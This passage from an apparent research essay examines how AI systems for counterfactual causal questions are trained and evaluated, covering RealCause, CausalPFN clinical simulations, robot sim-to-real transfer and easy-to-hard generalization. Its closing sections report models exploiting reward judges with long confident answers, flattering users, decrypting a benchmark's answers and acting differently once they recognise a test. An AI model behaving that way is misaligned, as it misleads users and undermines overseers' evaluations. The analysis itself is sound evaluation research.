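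In *RealCause*, Neal, Huang and Raghupathi (2020) tried to make the outcomes realistic too. They fit neural networks to a real dataset, one to predict who gets treated and others to predict the outcome with and without treatment. To simulate a case, they take a real person's covariates and draw a treatment and an outcome from these networks. Because the networks can generate outcomes both with and without treatment, the true average effect in the simulated data is known. Users can also adjust the size of the effect, how much it varies between people, and how strongly the covariates determine treatment.

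Neal and colleagues checked the realism of their data with statistical tests for distinguishing simulated records from real ones. Across eight datasets, only two tests found a difference, both on the same set of job-training records. The tests could detect some unrealistic data, since they rejected a simpler linear simulator on several datasets. But they can only compare what real records contain, and those include only one outcome per person. No such test could distinguish the two drug worlds in the previous section, even though they imply opposite counterfactuals.

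RealCause draws each person's outcomes with and without treatment independently. On the four datasets where Danisman and colleagues measured the correlation between these two outcomes, it was almost 0, compared with about 0.59 between real twins. Independent draws don't change average effects, but a method that always predicts widely varying individual effects will look well calibrated on RealCause, even if real drugs affect similar patients almost equally.

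The simulator also adds its own errors. In *Position*, Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) reproduced one of the original results, in which RealCause's average effect for IHDP was only 0.17 off the true value of 4.02. With other random seeds, the error averaged 0.38 and reached 1.77. With other versions of IHDP, it averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45. The method that ranked best with one seed or version could be among the worst with another, so a ranking from a single run of RealCause is weak evidence.

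### A test in which every assumption holds

The best evidence on whether these problems matter for causal networks comes from *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, a March 2026 study in which medical researchers in Paris built two simulated scenarios from real patient data.

In one scenario, patients have an endoscopic examination of the bile and pancreatic ducts. The treatment is cutting a small muscle at the opening of the pancreatic duct, and the outcome is inflammation of the pancreas. Four yes-or-no characteristics influence both the treatment and the outcome, and the true average effect is about 6 percentage points. In the other scenario, breast cancer patients may receive chemotherapy after surgery, and the outcome is death or recurrence within five years. Eight yes-or-no characteristics influence both, and chemotherapy lowers the risk by about 10 percentage points.

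To simulate a patient, the program draws a combination of characteristics, then draws a treatment and an outcome at the frequencies found among real patients with that combination. This preserves the characteristics' complicated interactions. The researchers generated 1,000 datasets at each of three sizes and used each method to estimate the average effect with a 95% interval. A well-calibrated method's intervals should contain the true effect in about 950 of the 1,000 datasets at each size.

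The table gives the percentage that did. Weighting counts each patient in inverse proportion to the probability of the treatment they received. Standardization predicts every patient's outcome with and without treatment and averages the difference.

| Method | Pancreas, 200 patients | 500 | 1,000 | Breast cancer, 200 patients | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 76.3 | 67.4 | 54.3 | 67.1 | 69.7 | 67.6 |
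| Logistic regression, weighting | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 75.1 |
| Logistic regression, standardization | 94.5 | 94.7 | 94.5 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| TabPFN, weighting | 94.3 | 94.7 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 92.5 | 91.1 |

CausalPFN did badly in both scenarios, and in the pancreas scenario it got worse with more data. As the number of patients grew, its intervals there narrowed from 14.2 points wide to 6.5, but its estimates stayed off by about 3 points on average, half of the true effect. Its intervals were also too narrow even apart from the average error. After the researchers corrected for that error, coverage was still only about 84% in the pancreas scenario and 69–74% in the other.

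The older methods were not perfect either. Logistic regression with weighting fell to 75.1% in the breast cancer scenario because the researchers deliberately used a simple version that ignores interactions. That simplification did little harm to standardization. TabPFN, which also trained on synthetic worlds, did well with weighting, so synthetic training alone was not enough to cause the failure. However, its coverage was only 75–88% when a single TabPFN model handled the standardization. TabPFN did best when it only had to predict who gets treated and a standard formula did the causal part. It was also very slow, taking up to four and a half hours for one dataset.

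The study is useful because it rules out the usual explanations for CausalPFN's failure. Ignorability, CausalPFN's central assumption, holds, and every kind of patient has some chance of receiving either treatment, so the data determine the effect. A simple regression succeeds on the same tables, so they contain enough information. The two main remaining explanations are that these worlds differ too much from CausalPFN's training worlds, or that the network calculates its intervals badly everywhere.

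Danisman and colleagues' results count against the second explanation. On data drawn from its own prior, their retrained CausalPFN produced 95% intervals that contained the true individual effect 96.4% of the time. But they tested a different version of the network and a different kind of interval, so there may still be a fault in how CausalPFN builds intervals for average effects. The Paris researchers suspect that such a fault contributes, and they did not test for mismatch directly.

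CausalPFN's prior also contains little confounding, as Melnychuk and colleagues found, so the network may underestimate it. In the two clinical scenarios, confounding shifts a plain comparison of the groups by about 0.2 standard deviations of the outcome, roughly ten times as much as in IHDP. CausalPFN's errors were in the same direction as the plain comparison's but smaller, as if it had removed only part of the confounding. A general tendency to underestimate effects could produce the same pattern. Two scenarios with only yes-or-no variables can't show how often this happens, but they do show that good benchmark scores don't guarantee trustworthy intervals on realistic patients.

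### Why synthetic tests are still necessary

Poinsot and colleagues still defend synthetic data, arguing that the fault lies in how researchers use it. Nobody can check a counterfactual method without constructing at least part of the world. Randomized trials can check average effects, but they are expensive and often unethical, and people drop out of them. In a constructed world, researchers can also change one feature, such as the strength of confounding, and see which methods fail.

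The clinical simulations support this argument, since they too are synthetic. They were informative because they were built from real patient frequencies by people who were not promoting a causal network of their own. Poinsot and colleagues complain that researchers often design simulations to show off their own method, fix the graph or the amount of confounding in advance, and test only on worlds that satisfy the method's assumptions. They recommend also testing on worlds that violate those assumptions. Even a well-designed simulation, however, contains only what its builders knew how to model.

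A physical device can contain effects its builders did not think of. In 2025, Juan Gamella, Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann described two machines they call causal chambers, a small wind tunnel and a light tunnel. A computer controls settings such as fan speeds, lamp brightness and the angles of polarizing filters, while sensors record quantities such as air pressure and light intensity. The builders know from the machines' design and the physics which settings affect which sensors, and they can confirm each link by changing one setting at a time, but the measurements still include the imperfections of real sensors.

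Such a machine can test something close to a counterfactual. Two ideal polarizing filters at an angle θ let through cos²θ of the polarized light, which is a quarter at 60° and all of it at 0°. Suppose a sensor reads 20 at 60° and the lamp's brightness is hidden. Abduction gives a brightness of 80, so the sensor would have read about 80 at 0°. The operator can then turn the filter to 0° and compare the reading. Holland's two assumptions, that timing doesn't matter and that earlier settings don't affect later readings, are reasonable here. The sensor's momentary noise will differ on the second reading, so the check is very good but not exact.

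The chambers are much simpler than a hospital. No patient or doctor chooses the settings, so researchers have to program any confounding themselves, for instance by making the fan speed depend on a variable that they then hide. A network that fails on a wind tunnel probably shouldn't be trusted elsewhere, but success there is little evidence that it would work in medicine.

### A staged test of transfer

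Simulations, machines and real studies have different weaknesses, so a good test of transfer would use all of them in order of increasing distance from the training worlds:

1. *New worlds from the training generator.* This checks whether the network has learned its own prior. Not all networks pass. A version of Use What You Know that Danisman and colleagues retrained had 95% intervals that contained the true individual effect only 84% of the time within its own prior.
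2. *Whole families of generators that training left out.* New random weights are not enough. A network that trained on weighted sums with added noise should face worlds with thresholds, yes-or-no variables, strong confounding and other noise conventions, preferably written by a different team. The testers should also change the units and include a baseline that sorts by variance or R², to see how much of the score such clues explain.
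3. *Physical systems with known mechanisms*, such as the causal chambers. The testers would hide some of the settings and compare the predictions with new readings.
4. *Real cases with measurable outcomes.* The network would estimate an average effect from ordinary records, and a randomized trial of the same treatment in similar people would supply the comparison. For individual effects, the nearest equivalent is a patient with a stable chronic condition who alternates between two drugs.

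At every step, the testers should report calibration as well as accuracy, because nobody will correct the network's answers to real questions. For intervals, they should report both how many contain the truth and how wide they are, since a network could otherwise reach 95% coverage by making every interval enormous. For a language model that gives probabilities, they should check that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A network whose intervals widen in unfamiliar worlds may still be useful, but one whose intervals shrink around a wrong answer, as CausalPFN's did in the pancreas scenario, is much more dangerous.

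More realistic tests provide less evidence. With 1,000 simulated datasets, measured coverage would typically differ by chance from a true coverage of 95% by only about 0.7 points. With 20 trials, a perfectly calibrated network should miss about once and one with a true coverage of 85% about three times, so the test would often fail to tell them apart. The comparison must also allow for the trials' own margins of error.

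For questions that come without a causal model, the last step should also test whether a system can choose suitable assumptions. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) contains 174 causal questions about 139 real datasets, taken from 73 published papers and three textbooks. A system must state its research design, including the treatment, the outcome and the variables to control for, and then give an estimate with a margin of error. Scoring the two parts separately shows whether a wrong answer came from the design or the calculation. Because the questions come from published analyses, a high score would mostly show that a system reasons like the researchers who did those analyses, who also had to rely on untestable assumptions.

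## What robots trained in simulation suggest about transfer

For many years, robot engineers have trained policies, the networks that choose a robot's movements, in physics simulators because real robots are slow, expensive and easy to break. They then run the trained policy on a real robot and count how often it succeeds. They call this sim-to-real transfer.

Every simulator is inaccurate in some way. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that most simulators treat a robot's parts as perfectly rigid, simplify friction, and ignore the battery, whose falling voltage weakens the motors. A policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting such errors, then fail on the real robot.

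The most popular remedy is domain randomization. Engineers train the policy on many versions of the simulator with different friction, masses, lighting, camera positions and delays. If the ranges are wide enough, the policy should handle the real world as it would another version of the simulator. Supporters of broad causal generators similarly hope that an AI trained on a wide enough range of random causal models will be able to handle real causal questions.

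### From random textures to humanoid robots

An early success involved only vision. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, 2017) trained a network to locate simple objects on a table, using simulated images with random colors, patterns and lighting and up to ten irrelevant objects. Its average error was about 1.5 cm on real photographs, compared with 0.3–0.5 cm in simulation, and a robot using it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. The training images were varied but not at all realistic. Accuracy fell sharply when the network was trained with fewer than 1,000 textures. Leaving the irrelevant objects out of training raised the error on cluttered tables from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, so variety in textures did not make up for missing variety in clutter.

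Two years later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a five-fingered hand at OpenAI to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, while ordinary software worked out which faces to turn. Their program started with one simulator calibrated to the real hand. It widened the range of a setting, such as friction or cube size, whenever the policy did well at the edge of the current range. The policy got about 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months. On the real hand, with a cube that had built-in sensors, it completed a full scramble of 43 moves, which is as hard as solving the cube, in 2 of 10 trials, and at least half of it in 6 of 10. With cameras alone, it never completed the full scramble and got halfway in 2 of 10 trials.

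The researchers also compared several policies on an easier task, turning a block to a requested position. The table gives the average number of successes in a row, up to 50.

| How the ranges were set | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, longer training at larger scale | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policies in the top two rows did about equally well in simulation, but one did five times as well as the other on the real robot hand. A network that answers questions about individual counterfactuals can only ever be scored in simulation.

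The method has since improved greatly. Aljalbout and colleagues report that policies trained in simulation have beaten human champions at drone racing. Rayyan, Li and colleagues (*FetchMan*, August 2026) trained a humanoid robot in more than 150,000 simulated scenes to walk up to an object and pick it up. With no real training data, it succeeded in 73.3% of attempts in unfamiliar real scenes. Yang, Liu and colleagues (*Zero-HLM*, October 2026) built simulated copies of real scenes from smartphone images. People gave 45 demonstrations by remote control in the simulator, and the researchers turned these into 4,800. A humanoid trained only on these simulated demonstrations completed 66.7% of its tasks, 20 percentage points more than the same model trained on real demonstrations.

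Some engineers, however, train robots on real demonstrations, with or without simulation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a project in which training on both real demonstrations and simulated data raised average success on six real tasks from 45% to 83%. In *FINGR*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) taught a robot hand from 36 recorded sequences of a person operating it, without any simulated practice, and it solved ten out of ten scrambled cubes. These were the smaller 2×2×2 cubes, and the robot could put them down to change its grip, so the task was easier than OpenAI's.

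Which settings the engineers vary also matters. In one real-world test in *AffordSim* (2026), a robot had to put a banana on a plate. The best policy succeeded in 5 of 10 trials after training with varied backgrounds, lighting and object positions, but in only 1 of 10 when the positions had not varied in training. Widening the range of positions helped at first, then stopped helping. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) likewise found that varying the camera position and table height helped most, and varying everything together worked best.

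*Physical AI* points out that a policy can adapt only to differences in the settings that engineers chose to vary. The same limitation applies to models trained on data from causal generators, which is why the shortage of confounding in widely used priors matters.

### How a policy recognizes its world

Domain randomization works partly because many policies have memory. OpenAI's policy could use its first few movements to estimate how heavy, slippery or large the cube was, and then adjust.

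Akkaya and colleagues measured how quickly a policy flipped a cube in 10,000 simulated trials. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which settled at around 4 seconds each. When the researchers erased the policy's memory or suddenly changed the physics partway through a trial, the policy slowed down and then recovered.

The researchers also trained a separate small network to predict, from the policy's memory, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. At the start of a trial its predictions were close to chance, but within about five seconds they were right more than 80% of the time. Nobody had trained the policy to record the cube's size. Predictions of the cube's mass reached only 50–60% accuracy, perhaps because mass matters less for turning the faces. In the block task, policies trained on wider ranges held more information about the block's size.

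This resembles abduction, since the policy infers hidden circumstances from what has happened so far. Similarly, a prior-data fitted network infers which kinds of world could have produced a given table of data. The robot results are therefore good evidence that training in many random worlds can teach a network to identify which one it is in.

### When domain randomization is guaranteed to work

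Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out conditions under which a policy trained this way must do well. They treat the simulator as a set of worlds that differ in how they respond to actions, and assume that training finds the policy with the best average score across the set. The sim-to-real gap is then

Gap = (best possible score in the real world) − (trained policy's score in the real world)

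Memory lets a robot adapt to the world it is in. Suppose a door opens only when pushed in one world and only when pulled in another, and the robot must open it 1,000 times. A policy without memory can always push, always pull or choose at random, and each of these fails an average of 500 times across the two worlds. A policy with memory can try pushing first and switch to pulling if that fails, so it fails at most once.

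For a set of M worlds and a task of H steps, Chen and colleagues prove that the gap is at most of the order of

D √(M³ H log(MH))

where D limits how many steps the robot needs, on average, to get from any situation to any other. Apart from the logarithm, the total loss grows with the square root of H, so the loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. A task 100 times as long has about a tenth of the loss per step. If every pair of worlds responds noticeably differently to at least one action, the total loss grows even more slowly.

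Training for the best average also limits the robot's loss in any single world, as one step of the proof shows. Suppose some policy loses at most C in each of the M worlds. The trained policy has the best average, so its losses across all M worlds add up to at most M × C. Its loss in the real world therefore can't exceed M × C.

The guarantee depends on four conditions:

- *The real world is in the set.* If the simulator leaves out something important, the theorem does not apply.
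- *Worlds like the real one are not too rare.* When the set is infinite, the main term of the bound is divided by the probability of drawing a world close to the real one. If that probability is one in a million, the guarantee is worthless. The policy must also score similarly in similar worlds.
- *The policy has memory.* Without it, the loss per step may never shrink.
- *No mistake is permanent.* If a robot can get stuck for good while finding out which world it is in, the gap can be almost as large as the whole score.

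The theory does not yet cover most real robots. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that all known guarantees require a finite number of possible actions, whereas most robots can choose any force or speed within a range. But memory also matters in continuous control. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) gives collections of systems that a controller with a short memory can keep stable but no memoryless linear controller can.

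### What robots have that counterfactual questions lack

The guarantee is strongest for long tasks because the robot sees the results of its actions and can correct early mistakes. A counterfactual answer is like a task with one step and no visible result. If the robot had only one try at the door, memory would not help, and it would fail half the time.

A causal network can first study a table of thousands of patients to learn which world it is in, as a robot does through its early movements. This helps if different worlds produce different tables. The two drug worlds described earlier, A and B, produce the same table and the same experimental results, but give opposite answers about the patient who took the drug and recovered. A robot wouldn't need to tell such a pair apart, because any policy gets the same score in two worlds that respond identically to every action. Robot control requires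 knowledge of interventions, the middle level of the causal ladder, while the patient's question is on the top level. This difference seems the most important, because neither a better simulator nor more practice would remove it.

Engineers can also find out when a simulator is wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend a procedure that ends with testing the policy on the real robot, adjusting the simulator and training again. Engineers who looked only at simulated results would have chosen the worse of two versions of OpenAI's vision network. Without randomization, the network's error in judging the cube's orientation was about 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. With randomization, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

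Researchers can check a causal network's average effects against randomized trials and repair the generator if the two disagree, but they cannot check its answers about individuals this way. In the bishop example, no experiment on those variables would show that a generator had used the wrong noise convention.

The third difference is how much people know about the mechanism. Robot engineers know the laws of motion, and their uncertainty is mostly about quantities such as friction and mass. In medicine and economics, people are often unsure which variables matter and which ones cause which. A generator can vary the causal graph too, but there are so many possible graphs that worlds close to the real one may be extremely rare. A network could still do well, but Chen and colleagues' theorem would not guarantee it.

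Human behavior is hard to simulate even in robotics. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulated people usually follow fixed patterns of movement or react to the robot in simple ways, because real behavior depends on context and is often irrational. A simulator for questions about recessions or crime would have to consist largely of simulated people.

### Carrying a finding from one population to another

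Researchers can sometimes show by argument that a causal finding holds in a new setting. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call an effect transportable if it can be computed for a target population from experiments in a source population and observations of both.

In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, the answer is

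P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here z is an age group, P refers to Los Angeles and P\* to New York. The formula weights the trial's result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population. Suppose 80% of younger people and 40% of older people recover with the treatment. If three quarters of people in Los Angeles are younger, 70% recover there. If half of New Yorkers are younger, the estimated recovery rate for New York is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%.

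Now suppose nobody recorded age, only whether each person spoke the local language well. Language skill has no effect on recovery, but younger people tend to have more of it. In the trial, 75% of skilled speakers and 55% of the others recovered. Skilled speakers make up 75% of people in Los Angeles and 62.5% in New York. Putting language skill into the formula gives 67.5% for New York, which is wrong under either of two simple explanations:

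- If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers just learn the language later, the correct figure is still 70%.
- If half of New Yorkers are younger, and language skill depends on age as it does in Los Angeles, the correct figure is 60%.

The share of skilled speakers is the same in both cases, so researchers cannot use it to tell which explanation is right. They have to know why the cities differ.

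Pearl and Bareinboim record this knowledge in a selection diagram, a causal graph with an extra marker on every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. Leaving a marker out means claiming that the mechanism is the same in both. If the only marker is on the treatment, because people in one city seek it more often, the trial result carries over unchanged. If the only marker is on age, the formula above is needed. If every variable has a marker, we can learn nothing about the target from the trial. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a complete procedure for deciding from any such diagram whether the effect is transportable, and the procedure returns the formula if it is.

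*A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that move among people. The robot keeps the causal graph it learned in simulation and uses real sensor data to update only the probabilities. This assumes that the graph is the same in simulation and reality. Earlier work supports this assumption, since causal models learned separately in each setting had consistent structures.

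Similarly, a synthetic causal world can be the source and a hospital the target. Someone must then specify which of the generator's mechanisms also hold in the hospital, but a random graph with random weights gives no reason to think any of them do.

Counterfactuals also require "cross-world" assumptions about how one unit's outcomes under different treatments are related, as *Transport for Conditional Sampling* (2026) notes. Algebra cannot replace these assumptions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) discusses a theorem that rewrites complicated counterfactuals as simpler ones, but points out that the rewriting does not supply an experiment to measure them. The builder of a synthetic world knows how the outcomes are related there, but has to assume that the same relationship holds in real patients.

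### The counterfactual questions most like robot control

Counterfactual questions about machines are the closest match to the problems that robots are trained on in simulation. Suppose a robot drops a cup, and an engineer asks whether a tighter grip would have held it. The physics is mostly known, and the cup's weight and slipperiness stay the same, so the engineer can test this by putting the cup back and trying the tighter grip. If the simulator's answers are repeatedly wrong, the engineer can fix the simulator.

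| Question | Is the mechanism known? | Do the hidden circumstances last? | Can anyone check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a tighter grip have held the cup? | Mostly | Usually | Nearly, by trying again |
| Would a patient with chronic pain have had a better month on the other drug? | Partly | Often | Roughly, by alternating the drugs |
| Would the pneumonia patient have recovered on the other antibiotic? | Partly | No | Only on average, in trials |
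| Would a different interest rate have prevented the recession? | No agreed model | No | No |

The success of domain randomization is a good reason to expect synthetic training to help with the question about the cup, and some reason to expect it to help with the one about chronic pain. It is much weaker evidence that such training would help with the other two. Even questions about machines can be hard to answer if the hidden cause was brief. If somebody bumped the robot's arm just before the cup fell, a second attempt would not include the bump, and the engineer could learn only how hard a bump the tighter grip would have withstood.

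## What training on easy questions suggests about questions nobody can check

Nobody can rerun the pneumonia patient's illness the way an engineer can let the robot try again to hold the cup. AI researchers face a milder version of this problem when questions are so hard that even experts often get them wrong, because wrong answers make poor training data. One solution is to train a model on easier questions, whose answers people know, and hope that it also improves on the harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. If it works well enough, synthetic causal worlds could supply the easy questions for training a model to answer harder ones about real counterfactuals.

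Researchers can measure the effect only on hard questions whose answers they know, and they keep those answers out of training. Their results are therefore direct evidence about questions that are difficult to check, but only indirect evidence about questions nobody can check.

### Two studies from 2024

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used school and college science questions, trivia, and arithmetic word problems. They sorted the questions into easy and hard by measures such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. In the main experiments, Llama-2-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, saw eight or ten solved examples in its prompt and then answered hard questions. The researchers compared easy examples with hard ones and with none at all:

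gap recovered = (score with easy examples − score with none) / (score with hard examples − score with none)

If a model scores 40% with no examples, 50% with hard ones and 48% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap. The measured figure was usually between 70% and 100%, but it fell when the examples were much easier than the test. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

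Ten questions for eight-year-olds can't teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples brought out knowledge it already had. This is encouraging for the view that language models know plenty of medicine and economics and lack only the procedure for using that knowledge to answer counterfactual questions. But the comparison with training on hard questions is a weak test, because ten hard examples can't teach much physics either.

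Training on easy data worked better than training on hard data when the hard data contained more mistakes, for instance when 10% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. This favors synthetic worlds, where a program computes the answers, over experts' guesses about real counterfactuals, since nobody knows how often those guesses are wrong. But Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions that people can rarely answer reliably even with great effort, such as unsolved scientific problems.

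In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a second model to judge solutions, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. They used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. The judge learned to score solutions step by step on problems from levels 1 to 3, then scored solutions to problems at every level.

One use of the judge is weighted voting. The first model writes many solutions to a problem, and each solution counts as a vote for its answer, weighted by the judge's score. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.1 each, while two give 15 and score 0.8 each. The answer 12 would win a plain majority vote, but 15 wins the weighted vote by 1.6 to 0.3. With weighted voting among 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on the test. Plain majority voting among 256 solutions gave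 43–46% for models of the same size trained on easy problems. The judge's advantage over plain voting was larger on harder problems.

The researchers also used the judge's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Their best 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.0%, compared with 33.0% for the previous best model, which had trained on all five levels. But most of the improvement came on the easier problems, as the percentages below show for two sets of training data.

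| Training data | Stage | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | SFT on easy problems | 28.2 | 12.2 |
| PRM800K | After reinforcement learning | 45.4 | 14.9 |
| MetaMath | SFT on easy problems | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| MetaMath | After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 16.0 |

The test has about 260 problems at levels 4 and 5, so the gains in the last column amount to roughly seven and three problems. The judge seems to have been more useful for choosing among many solutions than for teaching a model to solve harder problems. Choosing among solutions also helped in programming. A 34-billion-parameter model fully solved 3.3% of interview-level problems with a single attempt, and 10.7% when a judge trained only on introductory problems picked the best of 16 attempts.

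### Gains that stay close to the training difficulty

Later work found narrower effects. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by what language models get wrong instead of by what people find hard. They used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − β)</sup>)

Here θ is the ability of the language model taking the test and β is the difficulty of the question. The chance of a correct answer is 50% when the two are equal and 27% when β is one unit higher than θ. Kordi and colleagues estimated β for every question in six datasets, using recorded answers from more than 4,000 models for each dataset. They divided each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

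Models improved most on groups close in difficulty to the one they had trained on. When the gap was wide enough, they sometimes did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, training on the easiest tenth helped with neighboring groups, but accuracy dropped quickly from about the middle of the range onward. Seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

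Part of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues comes from how each team defined "hard". Kordi and colleagues found that human measures such as grade level had little to do with what models get wrong, so a set of "hard" questions chosen by grade probably contains many that are easy for a model. The two teams also made different comparisons. Hase and colleagues asked whether easy examples help as much as hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues asked whether training on one group of questions beats no training. On ARC, a set of school science questions that both teams used, Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from training on any group, which is consistent with easy and hard examples being equally good.

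The training method matters too, and Kordi and colleagues used only SFT. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 problems based on graphs that each had at most 14 nodes and edges combined, then tested them on larger graphs. Every method except plain SFT improved results on the larger graphs. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in the earlier experiments on code, helped most, but accuracy still fell as the graphs grew.

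The practical lesson for synthetic causal worlds is to train on questions of widely varying difficulty, measured by what models get wrong. Astorga and colleagues did something close to this by making the worlds larger as training went on. Starting with easy questions doesn't guarantee broader improvement, though. The smallest model that Lu and colleagues trained learned to copy numbers on easy questions and got no better at the rest.

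### A larger graph and an unknown graph

Going from four variables to ten makes a causal question harder, but the solver still follows the same steps, with more calculation. Hiding the graph makes it a different kind of question, because the solver must now work out which variables affect which. A model could learn to compute answers perfectly from stated graphs of any size without ever practicing that step.

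The easy-to-hard studies mostly don't test open questions. A level 5 mathematics problem states everything needed to solve it, just as a level 1 problem does. The college science questions come closer to open questions, because the model has to supply facts that the examples don't contain. But those facts are in textbooks, and each question has an agreed answer.

Even a slight change in the kind of question seems to reduce transfer. In the graph experiments, the same tasks in a different representation were harder for models than larger graphs were, although training in two stages helped considerably. A new representation is still a much smaller change than an unknown graph. UniCo's results fit this pattern, since its benefits were much smaller when the model had to supply the causal knowledge itself.

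A better set of easy questions would therefore include some that don't state a causal model but whose answers people can still check. Examples are why a program crashed and whether it would have crashed with a different input, or whether a patient with chronic pain would have had a better month on the other drug. The AI has to identify what matters, and people can then check its answer by rerunning the program or switching the drug. Such questions are harder to collect than synthetic ones, but they are more like the family's question.

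Even these would not be enough, because the evidence doesn't determine the answers to some real counterfactuals. An unsolved mathematics problem is hard because nobody has found the proof, but in the earlier example of two drug worlds with identical data, no analysis of the data could find the answer, so calling the question "harder" is misleading.

### Training a judge on synthetic worlds

The mathematics results suggest that synthetic worlds could also be used to train a judge, which would then grade answers to real counterfactual questions. Training data would be easy to produce, because a program could generate both correct solutions and deliberately faulty ones, such as solutions that leave out abduction, and label every step. The judge could then rank several answers to a real question, or its scores could serve as rewards where no program can check the result.

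Such a judge could catch mistakes in how a solution uses its own causal model. Suppose a solution to the first section's drug problem uses the model Y = 2X + U for a patient who scored 5 at a dose of 1, and predicts a score of 6 at a dose of 3. The judge could see without any knowledge of pharmacology that the prediction leaves out the patient's extra 3 points. It could also object when a solution confuses observation with intervention. For example, if 74% of the people who took a drug survived, it doesn't follow that 74% would survive if everyone had to take it.

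A judge trained on synthetic worlds could not tell whether the causal model itself is right. For the earlier table of 800 hospital patients, two solutions that make different assumptions about whether the fever or the drug came first reach opposite conclusions about the new antibiotic. Each conclusion follows correctly from its assumptions, so the judge should give both solutions full marks. The causal arrows in synthetic worlds are random, so training on them teaches the judge nothing about which arrows are plausible in a hospital. A judge built from a large language model might have learned from its training text that infections cause fevers, but then it can be wrong in the same ways as the model it is judging.

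This is the main difference from mathematics, where a problem's premises are stated and a valid step is valid at every level. The judge would be most useful if it required each solution to state its assumptions and then checked that the answer follows from them. A doctor could review the assumptions without checking the arithmetic.

A judge can also learn the conventions of the generator that produced its training data. For the bishop question, a judge trained on UniCo's noise convention would mark 0.194 as correct and 0.119 as wrong, though both answers are defensible. A judge may also score one style of reasoning higher than another, as o4-mini did when its instructions called for low planning scores for solutions that tried several hidden values.

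These flaws become more serious when a model trains against the judge, because the model can learn to exploit them. *VeriGate* (2026) examined wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a judge of individual steps gave some of them high scores, and that these were generally longer than the low-scoring ones. In mathematics, researchers can limit the damage by combining the judge with a program that checks the final answer. No such program exists for real counterfactuals, so a model could learn to write long, confident explanations and nobody would notice from the scores.

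An imperfect judge can still be useful. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training on problems that a simple program can check with training on problems that it cannot. When a language model judged the answers in both cases, training on the hard-to-check problems led to a higher score, 43.41 against 41.18. Ordinary RLVR on the easy-to-check problems reached 39.63. Training on hard-to-check questions can therefore work better than training on easy-to-check ones, at least when the questions have definite answers and researchers can measure the result afterward.

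Using a judge to choose among a few answers seems safer than using it as a reward for long training. Even without training against the judge, Sun and colleagues found that picking the single highest-scoring solution worked less well than weighted voting, perhaps because the highest score sometimes went to a solution that fooled the judge.

### Whether a model behaves the same when nobody can check

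A model may be able to reason carefully about counterfactuals but not do so on real questions. Synthetic questions are easy to recognize because they have variables with names like "mevu" and give a probability for every mechanism, unlike a family's question about an antibiotic. If training rewards care only on synthetic questions, the model could learn to be careful only on those. It might also tell people what they want to hear. A grieving family may want to be told that nothing would have helped, while a family considering a lawsuit may want to be told that something would have.

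Recent models often notice when they are being tested. A forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), cites Anthropic's automated audits, in which Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognized a web-search test and decrypted its answers. A second AI system could read a model's reasoning and flag careless answers, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

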